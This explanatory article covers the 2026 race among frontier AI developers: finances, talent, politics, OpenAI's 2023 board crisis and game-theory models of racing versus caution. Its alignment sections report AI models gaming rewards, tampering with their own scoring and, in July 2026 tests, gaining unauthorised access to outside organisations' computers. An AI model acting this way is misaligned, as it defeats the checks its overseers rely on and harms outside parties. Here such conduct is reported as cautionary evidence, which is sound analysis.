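# The race between AI developers, and why their safety staff feel unable either to stop or to continue

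## What is the race between AI developers, and who takes part?

The race between AI developers is a competition among a small group of companies, most of them American, to build the most capable artificial intelligence models. Companies that train models at or near the highest existing level of capability are called frontier developers. In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind led the field, followed by Meta, SpaceX's xAI and a handful of Chinese companies. The competition is unusual because many of the people building the models, including executives, say the technology could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction, and they cite their competitors as a reason to continue.

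### From pretraining to release

A frontier model starts with pretraining. The developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values. The network repeatedly predicts what comes next, and each wrong prediction shifts the values slightly. This takes data centres full of specialised chips, which is a large part of why so few companies take part in the race. In *AI*, a comparison of the two leading developers, the commentator Parekh (2026) puts Anthropic's spending commitments for computing at about $895 billion and OpenAI's at about $750 billion.

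Pretraining also produces abilities that nobody chose. OpenAI has tracked how well its models predict text since the model behind the first ChatGPT, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the figures in November 2026. According to Parekh's account of them, whole new abilities appeared as the predictions improved, but no one knew in advance when they would, so developers have to test a model to find out what it can do.

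Further training follows, much of it reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model tasks in an artificial environment, such as programming problems with automatic checks, then scores its attempts and strengthens the behaviour that scored well. This helps turn a text predictor into an agent, a system that can use software and work through a long job by itself. Staff and outside organisations then test what the model can do, including dangerous things such as cyberattacks, and how it behaves when it has the chance to misbehave. In practice, the testing overlaps with the training.

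Developers release a model by selling access to it, usually with filters on its inputs and outputs. Release can happen in stages. Google gave its Gemini 4 Carbon model to selected users first, and developers use some models only internally for months.

### Alignment, and what safety staff can stop

Alignment means getting a model to pursue what its developers and users intend. The difficulty is clearest in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior scores well, whether or not the developer intended it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a small example from February 2026, when the company noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The model was also earning a reward meant for honesty by piling disclaimers onto its answers.

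Decent evidence suggests that cheating on small tasks can grow into something worse. Anthropic later deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that it knew were open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring to do well. The model had not behaved nearly as badly before that training, and neither did several models the company had already released. Anthropic does not think such cheating is the only source of misalignment.

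No one has a dependable way to make AIs behave well. Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing models, wrote in September 2026 that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He noted that this was his personal view (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

Safety staff are the employees who study, test or limit the dangers of their own company's models. They check training environments for flaws, watch training runs for bad behaviour, test the finished model and build the filters released with it. This work can interrupt training and testing, as Anthropic's account shows. After the odd behaviour in February, the company threw away three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. In April it froze changes to its main training environments for about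 a month, flagged more than a tenth of them as faulty, and restored those only after repairing them. In the summer it suspended cybersecurity tests on unreleased models and kept its riskier training environments switched off for several weeks.

The limits are in the same document. By spring 2026 Anthropic was turning out new environments faster than its checks could cope with, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed an automatic warning as a false alarm, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The interruptions lasted days or weeks and touched parts of the work. Whether to train the next model at all, and whether to release it, is generally for executives to decide, under what companies call a safety framework: published rules for what tests and safeguards a model needs before training or release goes on. Safety staff supply the test results and argue their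 case. (This is also one company's description of itself, written at a moment when it had every reason to look careful.)

Even a safety team with full authority inside its company could slow down only that company. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, meaning decisions that put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the field, which requires industry and government to coordinate.

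### The companies in late 2026

Most rankings still put two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, at or near the top, and Parekh calls the frontier "a two-horse race". OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and its founders quit OpenAI to start it in 2021. Huamani (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Anthropic has pitched itself ever since as the more safety-minded of the leading companies. The two have similar valuations. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and was worth about $1.2 trillion later that month, while OpenAI, still private, last raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

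Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, had a strong autumn and has the backing of Google, which designs its own AI chips. Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes the Muse models. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, has merged with the rocket company SpaceX. 钛媒体's *四位掌权者，四种命运*, a Chinese profile of the American AI giants, treats the merger as xAI's effective entry into the public stock market. The leading Chinese developers are Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu. Chinese companies have released many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly sell access to their best models without releasing the weights.

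Which developer leads depends on the week and the test. On October 27, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that combines nine tests into a single index, ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first, and Anthropic and OpenAI held all of the top five places. A day later, the firm ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Anthropic regained the lead with Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9. By November 17, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had taken second place, moving Google down to third (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

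The ranking differs on other tests. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on very hard professional tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3%, Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 16.4%, and the best model from any other company, Gemini 4 Carbon, came fifth with 10.9%. The top two models' lead may be larger, because their safety filters sometimes blocked a task and lowered their scores.

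Ordinary users rank the models differently. On Arena, a site where people vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them, Google's models held the first three places in the week to November 22, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly digest of the rankings. Meta's Muse Wonder came fourth, Claude Fable 5.2 only seventh, and the highest Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, 22nd. These votes measure what people like, so the hard tasks are probably a better guide to which company is closest to a dangerous capability.

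The Chinese companies trail on almost any general measure. According to the research group Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average. One likely reason is hardware. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

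All these rankings cover only models that outsiders can test. According to Parekh's reading of Pachocki's chart, OpenAI already has an internal model that predicts text better than any model it sells, so the public sees the race with a delay.

### Two meanings of "race"

People use the word for two different things, and a good deal of confusion follows.

One kind of race is the ordinary, continuous competition for customers, which has no finishing line. When the best models are about equally good, companies compete on things other than capability. Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute's yearly survey of the field, found four companies close together at the top of the Arena ranking in March 2026, with competitive pressure shifting towards cost and reliability. Autumn prices were consistent with this. OpenAI charged 20% less for GPT-6.2 Astra than for its predecessor, and Google launched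 Gemini 4 Carbon at half price. A company that falls behind in this kind of race can recover. Earlier in 2026, Kan's newsletter predicted the demise of Google's models, but by November it conceded that it had been wrong. By the count of Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, the record on Epoch's index of general capability has passed from one company to another 12 times since March 2023.

The other meaning is a race to be first to a decisive capability that would put its owner beyond competitors' reach or change the world irreversibly. This race has an end, and a developer that came second might never catch up. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, used the word in this sense when describing the company's staff as "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would act as responsibly as they would.

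The capability people usually mean is recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly does the research that produces more capable AI. Suppose a model does a year's worth of human research in a month, and the result is a better model that does the next year's worth in a week. A company that entered this cycle a few weeks before its rivals could be far ahead by the time they followed. This depends on each round shortening the next. If improvements get harder to find as fast as the AI gets better at finding them, the lead stays at a few weeks, and the second kind of race is no different from the first.

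SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as a hypothetical future AI that can improve itself automatically. In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen" across the industry. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because Amodei counts a partial cycle that still involves people.

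There is solid evidence for the partial cycle. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The evaluation group METR has also tested public models for skills useful in AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that those skills are getting harder to measure as they improve. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index against a previous best of 169, a bigger jump than the earlier trend for such models implied, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is a single data point. However, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's office and found that none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. So AI now does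 a large share of the labour, but a cycle that runs without people is still a forecast.

### The summer of 2026, and the puzzle

In July 2026, about a week apart, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models being tested had gained unauthorised access to the real computer systems of outside organisations. The damage was small, and both companies suspended some of their testing while they added safeguards.

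The effect on the debate was much larger. Amodei had thought the 2023 calls for a slowdown made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for developers to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. After the incidents, he argued that more capable models with the same faults could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. He also argued that current models were now good enough to learn from, if developers took the time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke publicly of a need to pace development, and more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed a statement asking the US government to help make a slowdown possible.

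The companies continued building AI. On August 28, less than six weeks after its disclosure, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than the best it had released. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said publicly that there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning systems far more intelligent than people.

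Some critics think the alarm is a sales technique, meant to raise valuations and bring in regulation that only the biggest companies could comply with. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report this view in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* but don't share it. They had talked for months with dozens of people inside the companies, who sounded more and more frightened. The critics may be right about some of the public statements, but the resignations of researchers that autumn are harder to explain as a sales technique.

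If the fear is mostly real, we need to explain why developers keep building the technology. Marks attributes this to commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Amodei describes a dilemma Anthropic has faced since its founding: building the technology too fast is reckless, but not building it deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian governments. Many of the people closest to the work accept both sides of this dilemma. They think someone more careless will replace them if they stop, but that continuing helps bring about what they fear.

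## Why do companies keep building when their own leaders want to slow down?

Companies keep building partly because leaders such as Amodei and Altman want a slowdown that also binds their competitors. Before it could sell shares to the public, Anthropic had to publish a prospectus describing its business and its risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the company will admit outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors but thinks the rest of its plan for pacing has to cover the whole industry. Meanwhile, Anthropic and its competitors keep building under pressures that are mostly ordinary for a business but unusually large.

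### Money

A frontier developer sells access to its models and raises money from investors who expect it to sell far more. Revenue and investment both pay for computing power, which the company uses to train the next model and run it for customers. A better model brings in more revenue and more investment. The timing is awkward because the company must commit to paying for data centres years before it knows how much demand there will be.

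Anthropic has to keep growing, or keep raising money, to honour the deals it has signed. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's leases and other deals require it to spend $900 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion in the next 12 months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, a rate of about $67 billion a year. At that rate, the bill for the next 12 months is slightly larger than the company's entire revenue, before it pays any staff.

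Anthropic's computing contracts leave it little room to slow down. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that some of them require minimum payments regardless of demand. If Anthropic misses certain obligations, it could default on others, have to repay its debts early and lose access to the computers. Some of the money goes to Google, a competitor, under an agreement that Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese breakdown of the prospectus, puts at about $114.5 billion.

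To help pay for all this, Anthropic went public. On November 18 it priced its shares at $83, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, though its market value fell well below that later in the month. The sale raised $81 billion, the most in Wall Street history, and NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) also reports a $26 billion private placement.

Whether Anthropic makes a profit depends on the accounting. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but about $72 billion of that was a non-cash charge from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments as the company's value rose. In the second quarter it made its first operating profit, $974 million.

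OpenAI is in a weaker position. In 2025 it spent $34 billion and brought in $13 billion in revenue (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but losses were still widening (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Microsoft also takes a fifth of the revenue under an old agreement. Investors cover the gap, most recently in the round described in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). People who invest at that price are paying for growth, so a year without a new model would be very hard to justify to them.

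The legal duty to shareholders matters less than one might expect. Directors of a conventional company may have to accept whatever pays the owners best. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter's board, which could hardly refuse Elon Musk's very high offer even if it thought he was the wrong owner. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, are public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh the public good against profit. Anthropic's founders also keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so outside investors cannot outvote them. Anthropic's firmest obligations are to the landlords, cloud companies and lenders it has signed contracts with. Shareholders matter mainly because the company will probably want more of their money.

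### Customers

Usage fees made up 83% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Customers who pay by usage can switch to another company's model the next day, and Anthropic's prospectus warns that they can cut their usage fairly quickly. A developer that falls behind may therefore lose income within weeks but still have computing bills to pay for years. OpenAI is similarly exposed because most of its revenue also comes from businesses, according to its president, Greg Brockman (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

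The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recovery to new models, lower prices and agents that automate work, and notes that Anthropic's growth slowed. Mowshowitz says Anthropic had a weaker quarter partly because users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentions worries about how Anthropic retains customers' data, and claims that usage dips at that time of year.

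This evidence is indirect, because nobody tracked individual customers from one company to the other. Anthropic also grew by 45% in the "slow" quarter, adding roughly $5 billion of quarterly revenue to OpenAI's about $3 billion. In a market growing this fast, a company can lose ground to a rival and still have far more business than it had in the spring.

A good quarter does little to secure a company's position, though. By the end of November, OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year, no higher than two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that Anthropic's lead could be fleeting, particularly with Google planning to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion.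 Nobody knows what would happen to a leading developer that sold the same model for a year while its rivals released three or four new ones, and managers have good reason to avoid that risk.

### Researchers

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and they take much of that knowledge with them when they change jobs, so AI companies pay very high salaries. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) mentions Anthropic advertisements offering around $400,000 for entry-level jobs, and eight- or nine-figure packages from its competitors for top engineers. Anthropic's revenue per employee also rose from $1.4 million in September 2025 to more than $6.6 million a year later.

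If a company stopped capabilities research for six months, the people who do that research would have little to do, and a rival could offer them more money and a new model to work on. The company would end the pause weaker, and the rival would be stronger and have some of the company's methods. This is plausible, and people do move between companies. Anthropic was founded by people who left OpenAI, and Coxon worked on training models at both companies within three years.

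Not everyone who leaves an AI company joins a faster one. Yicai's *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练* (2026), a Chinese news report on that September's resignations, describes how Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR after turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Engels thought capital and competition were sweeping everyone along. A company that looks reckless can also lose people, but it probably loses safety staff before the capabilities researchers it needs to keep up.

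Anthropic's listing makes it easier for employees to leave, because they can now sell shares they have already earned, and many will become millionaires. But those still waiting for shares have a direct interest in a high share price, which depends on growth.

### Recursive self-improvement

If AI speeds up AI research, a short delay may leave a developer increasingly far behind in capability. For example, a developer's models might double in research ability in six months, with each later doubling taking 80% as long as the one before. A rival on the same path, three months behind, would stay three months behind, but the gap in ability would grow. At first, the leader's models would be about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. By the time the leader had finished ten doublings, they would be nearly eight times as capable. If every doubling took six months, the ratio would stay at 1.4. A company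 that expects its progress to accelerate will see a three-month pause as a much bigger sacrifice than three months of sales.

Anthropic appears to believe something close to this. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get there. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic also says in the prospectus that Claude models increasingly do its research, including safety research. The company concedes in the same document that the models' abilities may advance faster than it can develop and check safety measures for them.

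So far no developer's lead has compounded, and the top place still changes hands often. The pressure to hurry therefore rests on a forecast that a lead could start to compound. A manager who puts even a modest probability on such runaway growth has a reason to hurry now, because by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to catch up.

### China

Politicians in Washington often describe AI as a contest with China, and the Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. A government that sees things this way wants data centres built quickly and is suspicious of rules that might slow American companies down. A developer that paused could expect little thanks for it. Developers make a version of the argument themselves, as Amodei does when he worries about leaving the technology to authoritarian governments. (Whether a Chinese company really would take over is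 a separate question.)

Chinese companies could also put pressure on American ones by competing for their customers. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, says that open Chinese models will probably answer almost any request, and wonders whether American companies will rethink their own restrictions.

Political pressure is harder to trace to a particular decision than the pressure from a computing lease, but Anthropic's dispute with the federal government is a good example of what can happen to a company that refuses a government demand. In February 2026 President Trump announced that he was ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, a category that could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated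 the company a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

That dispute was about military uses, not the pace of development. It shows that refusing the government can be expensive, but nine months after Anthropic refused, investors bought more of its shares than any company had ever sold in an initial public offering.

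### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

Several of these pressures acted on OpenAI at once over five days in 2023. On November 17, its board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board ran the non-profit that controlled the company. It had formal authority to remove anyone, and its duty was to the non-profit's mission rather than to investors.

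Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, quickly offered to hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. Four days after the dismissal, he had his job back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

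The record doesn't support the common account of Altman's dismissal, in which a safety-minded board tried to slow AI down and lost. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that people still dispute the exact dynamics, but that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. Emmett Shear, the board's interim chief executive, also said at the time that the dismissal was not over a specific disagreement about safety. The staff had mixed motives too. Many were loyal to Altman or furious at how the board had behaved, and a planned share sale that would have made some of them rich was now in doubt.

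The case shows that a legal right to stop a company gives a board little power when the staff can leave together. The board controlled OpenAI, but within a weekend most of the people who made the company valuable could move to Microsoft, which had plenty of computing power for them. If the directors had been trying to halt a dangerous project, they would have faced the same problem, and the project might have continued at Microsoft.

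The board might also have had more support, but it barely explained itself in public and never gave employees a danger to weigh against their loyalty and their shares. If a board dismissed a chief executive in late 2026 with evidence that a model was unsafe, many of its employees would already have signed a statement about slowing down. Perhaps half of them would stay, though no board has tried this.

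Both companies have since rewritten their rules. At OpenAI, Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether to release a model, but a safety committee within the non-profit can now block a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company directly elects three of the seven directors. It also nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but a committee that the founders will probably control must approve the appointment. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar who studies these arrangements, told Stokel-Walker he hadn't seen any explicit requirement for Anthropic's management to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. None of these changes fixes the weakness that undid OpenAI's board, because employees of both companies can still leave.

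### How much of this is forced?

Some of the pressure to keep building is outside any one company's control. No manager at Anthropic can stop OpenAI from releasing a better model, or stop customers from switching to it. Rivals will keep bidding for researchers whatever one company decides, and voters choose the government in Washington.

Much of the remaining pressure to keep building started as a choice. Anthropic chose to sign $900 billion of computing deals, up from the $750 billion Mills reported in late October. Going public was also a choice. When OpenAI filed its own confidential paperwork in June, it said it might wait because some of the things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company" (Mawson, 2026, *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question*). It has since postponed its listing until 2027. Growth targets are the clearest case, since OpenAI's autumn sales disappointed partly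 because the company had projected more.

These choices constrain a company once it has made them. Anthropic's leaders signed the leases when they already believed they might one day need to stop, and each lease makes stopping more expensive. They would answer that a company without the computers would not be at the frontier, so its caution would not matter. That may be right, but an argument for accepting the constraint does not show that they had no choice.

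These spending commitments also constrain companies less than their size suggests. Paying for a data centre doesn't oblige a company to train a more powerful model in it. The company could use the chips to serve existing models to customers or for safety research. Pausing training wouldn't by itself break any of the payment obligations, but the company would run into trouble later, as rivals' models improved and its customers left.

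Anthropic has enough money to get through a period like that. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion of it. That would cover the next year's $70 billion computing bill even if every customer left, with plenty left for salaries, and the share sale added about $80 billion. Ortutay expects the company to run through its cash quickly if it cannot keep raising money, which must be true over several years of planned spending but is not true over six months. Anthropic still grew by 45% in the third quarter after interrupting training and testing in the spring and summer.

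So these companies have some room to pause despite the competition. Anthropic could almost certainly afford to delay a model by a few months. OpenAI has less room, because it depends on investors to cover its losses. But the leaders are probably right that they would lose their place at the frontier if they paused for a year or more.

### Is "the race" a convenient story?

Some critics think the companies describe themselves as trapped because it suits them. If a race is inevitable, no company is fully responsible for taking part. Describing it that way also encourages investors to believe the prize is enormous, and it gives governments a reason to be lenient with domestic companies.

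Karpf makes a careful version of this case against Amodei. He accepts that competition can reduce safety and that Amodei's concern is genuine, though he doesn't accept that Altman's or Musk's is. But he writes that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". He also observes that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing everyone down, and that the proposals would require rivals to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. On his reading, every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, and the company can revise any part that gets in its way. He thinks governments should write the rules.

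The usual reply is that the insiders believe their own warnings. Coxon, who gave up a job at Anthropic to say so, insists that the technology's power is no marketing gimmick. Anthropic's prospectus offers some support for this, though people read it in opposite ways. Mills calls its warnings the wildest risk factors in the history of stock market listings. A cynic could answer that companies list every conceivable danger to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who takes the danger very seriously, thinks Anthropic played it down in the document to sound like a normal company. If talk of extinction were mainly a way to attract investors, a prospectus would be a strange place to tone it down.

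Coxon believes that the fear inside Anthropic is real, but also that joining the race in the belief that you can control how it ends is an arrogant gamble. A belief can be sincere and still be convenient for the person who holds it, especially if that person owns shares. A company's sacrifices are better evidence than its statements, and Anthropic's record is mixed. It lost federal customers rather than drop its limits on military use, but it did not put off the largest share sale in history.

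## When does competition make every developer less careful?

Competition makes developers less careful when cutting precautions greatly improves a company's chance of winning a prize it badly wants, and a rival is close enough behind to benefit from any delay. Economists' and game theorists' simple models of the race predict anything from companies taking no precautions to companies slowing down voluntarily. The predictions depend on a few assumptions about the prize, the danger and what each company knows about the others. These models can help identify which facts about companies matter, though they can't show how real companies behave.

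### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Suppose two companies each choose between being careful and being fast. A careful company holds off building a very powerful AI until someone knows how to control it. A fast company builds it now. If both are careful, nothing changes and each scores 0. If either is fast, one of them builds the AI and may lose control of it, which scores −40 for both. If the builder keeps control, it scores 10 and the other company scores −10. If both are fast, each is equally likely to build it first.

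With a 10% chance of disaster, a company that is the only fast one scores 5 on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40). The table gives one company's average score for each combination, and the same table applies to the other company.

| 10% chance of disaster | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 0 | −13 |
| **Fast** | 5 | −4 |

These scores create a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by being fast, whether its rival is careful (5 rather than 0) or fast (−4 rather than −13). Both are therefore fast and score −4, although both would score 0 if they were careful. Promising to be careful doesn't help much, even if the companies can watch each other perfectly, because each still gains by breaking the promise. They need enforcement, such as a government fine for any company that is fast. A fine of more than 9 points would make being careful the better choice whatever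 the rival did, so neither company would have to pay it.

Now raise the chance of disaster to 30% and leave everything else alone.

| 30% chance of disaster | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 0 | −19 |
| **Fast** | −5 | −12 |

This is an assurance game, often called a stag hunt. A company now does best to be careful if its rival is careful, but it still does best to be fast if its rival is fast, because it can no longer prevent the danger and might as well try to win. The companies can therefore both end up being careful, which both prefer, or get stuck being fast. A fine would help but isn't essential. Each company mainly needs good reason to believe that the other is holding back, so trust and verification matter most. With these scores, a company should be careful if it thinks there is more than about a 58% chance that its rival will be.

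The structure of this example, though not its numbers, comes from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher. The race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game when the chance of disaster exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is how bad a disaster would be. In this example the threshold is 10/50, or 20%. For someone who thinks a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is 10%. Amodei and Musk have both publicly put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, and the post concludes that, by the companies' own estimates, an agreement should be possible.

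In this model, how bad it is to lose does not affect where the switch comes, but it does affect how much the companies need to trust each other. If losing scored −30 instead of −10, the second table would still describe an assurance game, but a company would have to be about 74% sure that its rival would be careful before being careful made sense. People who think an agreement is hopeless often stress how terrible it would be to lose. Talk of losing to China as the worst possible outcome could make an agreement harder to reach, even where both sides would gain by keeping it.

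Real companies can also change speed and react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that care only about profit. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and when the more capable company gets ahead of that research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is high, endless racing is not stable, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never slows. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are stable, as in the assurance game.

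If the hazard above the safety line is constant, the middle range runs from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed, α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research at half of top speed, restraint becomes possible once the hazard reaches 0.5 per unit of time. If safety research moves at 90% of top speed, a hazard of 0.1 is enough. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, because a company gives up less growth by waiting for it.

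In the middle range, a company that slows down alone can hurt itself without getting its rival to slow down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader lets its rival catch up, then has to resume racing because the rival never slowed. The leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. The loss is small, but a company that cares only about profit won't accept it.

### How careful can the leader afford to be?

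In practice, a company can choose among many levels of caution. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner avoids disaster with probability s, and the losers' precautions make no difference.

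A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a loser minds a rival's safe win. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake only by going below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth slightly less than s − Δ to the second team. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore stays behind as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e. The leader's best choice is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1.

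With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the world has a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6 instead. The second team would then score 0.3 by staying behind and just under 0.3 by overtaking, so it stays behind. At an enmity of 0.3, the leader can choose total safety. If the teams are tied, any enmity reduces safety to zero.

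The leader in this model does not want to take risks, and gives up precautions only because the team behind would otherwise overtake it by giving up even more. The companies describe their own position in much the same way. First place was changing hands so often that the race looked tied in the autumn of 2026. But nobody knows how to convert a few points on an index into a value of Δ, and a company's real lead may be in models it hasn't released.

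Enmity is easier to change than capability. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) use the model to examine a proposal that companies promise in advance to give away a large share of any enormous profits from AI. Losing the race then matters less because the winner keeps less of the profits. Suppose the winner must give away half, and every company values the donations as highly as its own profits. That halves the effective enmity, so a leader with a lead of 0.3 and e = 1 moves from a safety level of 0.3 to 0.6. The gain is smaller if companies care less about the causes that receive the money. Bova and colleagues worry most that nobody will believe the promise, because a company that wins on this scale might have the power to obstruct any court that tried to enforce it.

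### More competitors and better information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team draws its capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, ability matters more than risk-taking. The table gives the chance of disaster under their formulas for μ = 2 and full enmity.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
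| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When everyone's capability is public, this is because the gap between the best two teams tends to shrink as the field grows, from an average of about 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. But if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a lot, extra teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to beat a large field.

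Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely when AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value and each would be better off if nobody reached it.

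The effect of information is more surprising. Teams in the Armstrong model are safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. A team that knows a rival is just behind also knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. A team with no idea where it stands has to weigh the same cut against a modest average improvement in its chances. (When both enmity and the importance of capability are low, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only your own, but knowing nothing is never worse than either.)

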